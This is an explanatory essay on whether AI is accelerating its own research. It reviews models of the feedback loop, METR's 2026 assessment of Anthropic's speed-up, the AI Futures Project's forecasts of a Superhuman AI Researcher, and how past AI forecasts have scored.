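In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the strength of the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, while 15%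 compounds to about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the loop is getting stronger. But engineers have overestimated their speed-ups before, so 9% may be too high.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the same model but estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. Naam argues that impressive gains on benchmarks bring sharply diminishing returns in practice, and that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace. Better AI may therefore maintain the trend rather than speed it up. The argument about resources is sound, since compute, staff and spending have all multiplied. Naam also saw no runaway acceleration in the data, but wrote this in September, before METR published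 its findings on Anthropic.

The loop strength can also change over time. If AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training, the others eventually limit progress, causing what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. For example, chip software that achieves 50% of the theoretical maximum can only double in efficiency, however good the AI that rewrites it. Until the easy improvements ran out, a growth spurt would look like the start of an explosion.

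*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces the single threshold with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given number of chips can do on those tasks. Both returns have to exceed 1, because if only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

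Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92 per year, by that of research staff, 0.86 per year. The return on capability is higher, at 3.45, because METR's time horizons have grown so fast. Each doubling of the horizon automates an estimated 60% of the remaining human work. The 60% figure comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose to test models, not to represent what researchers do.

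Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty in the inputs. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, and all the other inputs together account for 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

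Two estimates from the section on compute show how wide this uncertainty is. The sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues found would imply a return on efficiency of about 2.1, while the 1.9-fold gain in Patel and Han's experiments would imply about 0.7. Both estimates concern training efficiency, but Tadepalli's model needs the efficiency of running a finished model, for which the data are poorer. Tadepalli's model also omits the chips that researchers need for experiments, so it could leave out the most important bottleneck.

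Even an explosion in capability would probably level off eventually, forming an S-curve. At a loop strength of 1.2, the table above implies infinitely many doublings within 39 months, which is impossible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that each trip round the loop takes time, because each AI must be built before it can help build the next. Capability can't become infinite on a particular date unless this "generation time" shrinks towards zero. Once it can't shrink any further, the faster-than-exponential phase would probably end. Ord adds that capability might then level off many orders of magnitude above where it started.

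### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

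The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

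Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased internal models continue the steeper line, which makes a single jump much less plausible.

METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Lorica thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. One candidate, suggested by nostalgebraist, is Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough yet.

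Chips for experiments are another candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 · (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles the chips to match, progress doubles, but AI alone would have made it only 1.46 times as fast. Counting the chips separately brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%. Whether to count them separately depends on the question. If the company bought the chips because AI was useful, AI still caused the acceleration, but a chip shortage could stop it.

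The same formula explains why companies' other figures sound more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produces per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether the gain is even fourfold. With the number of chips unchanged, making staff four times as productive would make progress only 2.1 times as fast.

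Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

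A doubling of speed doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a loop strength of about 0.4, well below the threshold of 1, would be enough to explain it in the long run. But the speed-up is recent, and a stronger loop that had just begun to work could look the same. Measurements over another year or two, with separate figures for experiment chips, would help distinguish these possibilities.

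### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

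They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research that is automated | Late 2027 |
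| Extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because every method relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data. The earliest date also treats the 1.7 as exact. The model gave that measurement less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the measurement could be wrong, and discarding the other 96% of runs assumes that the measurement is right. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI's share were still 80%, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz.

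The group's earlier forecasts also show how much the results depend on the modelling. Between April and December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because the group had changed how it modelled the automation of research, and less because of new data. The group then brought its forecasts forward in April 2026, slightly in August and by much more in November.

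Other researchers expect a much longer wait. Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

### Which way the forecasts missed

Past forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI progress than most, had predicted a best score of 32%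 on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Part of the reason may be that combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold per year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two such companies start the year with equal revenue, their total grows about 6.8-fold that year and 8.3-fold the next, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. A forecaster who extended the total's past growth rate would have predicted too little revenue.

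There is no sign that forecasters underestimated the spread of AI as badly as they underestimated its abilities. OpenAI reached a billion weekly ChatGPT users seven months later than it had aimed to, and American firms' plans to adopt AI closely matched their later use. A company's target is partly meant to motivate, so the ChatGPT example is weak evidence of a general bias. Revenue could still beat the forecasts because existing customers spent more, for example by using coding agents more heavily.

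Forecasters who correct for past underestimates can also overshoot. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, Cotra raised the January forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast. But METR used new tasks, and Cotra's 100 hours referred to tasks like those in the old suite. That suite can no longer measure the best models, so nobody can check whether the revision was right.

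Forecasts of a slowdown have done no better so far. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold per year and predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. In November the growth rate was still about tenfold per year. The forecast could still prove right by the end of 2027, and researchers can check its explanation for the slowdown against data on how developers allocate compute.

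### What 18 months of scoring can test

Todd's results are good evidence that forecasters underestimate the growth rate of capability. The results can't show whether capability has a ceiling, because a distant ceiling barely affects growth over 18 months. A ceiling a thousand times today's time horizon would have lowered that horizon by only about 0.1% so far, whereas forecasts of capability scores have been off by a factor of three.

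Scoring forecasts can rule out low ceilings, as it did when new models passed the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' curve. It can also test particular reasons for a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips, if the forecaster says when the slowdown should appear. But questions that can be settled within 18 months leave out most of what people disagree about. Todd's record, for example, does not directly test a median forecast of 2040.

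The errors also aren't independent. Reasoning models and coding agents raised mathematics scores, time horizons and Anthropic's revenue in the same period, so a forecaster who didn't anticipate them would have been wrong on all three. Dozens of missed questions may mostly reflect one surprise, which makes it hard to say whether forecasters will underestimate the next 18 months too.

The next informative date is the end of 2027. We can take 50% as the AI Futures Project's probability that AI will beat top experts by then, and Erdil's 20% as an upper limit on his probability of the same event. If AI does beat top experts by then, the result would favour the AI Futures Project by at least 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result would favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1.
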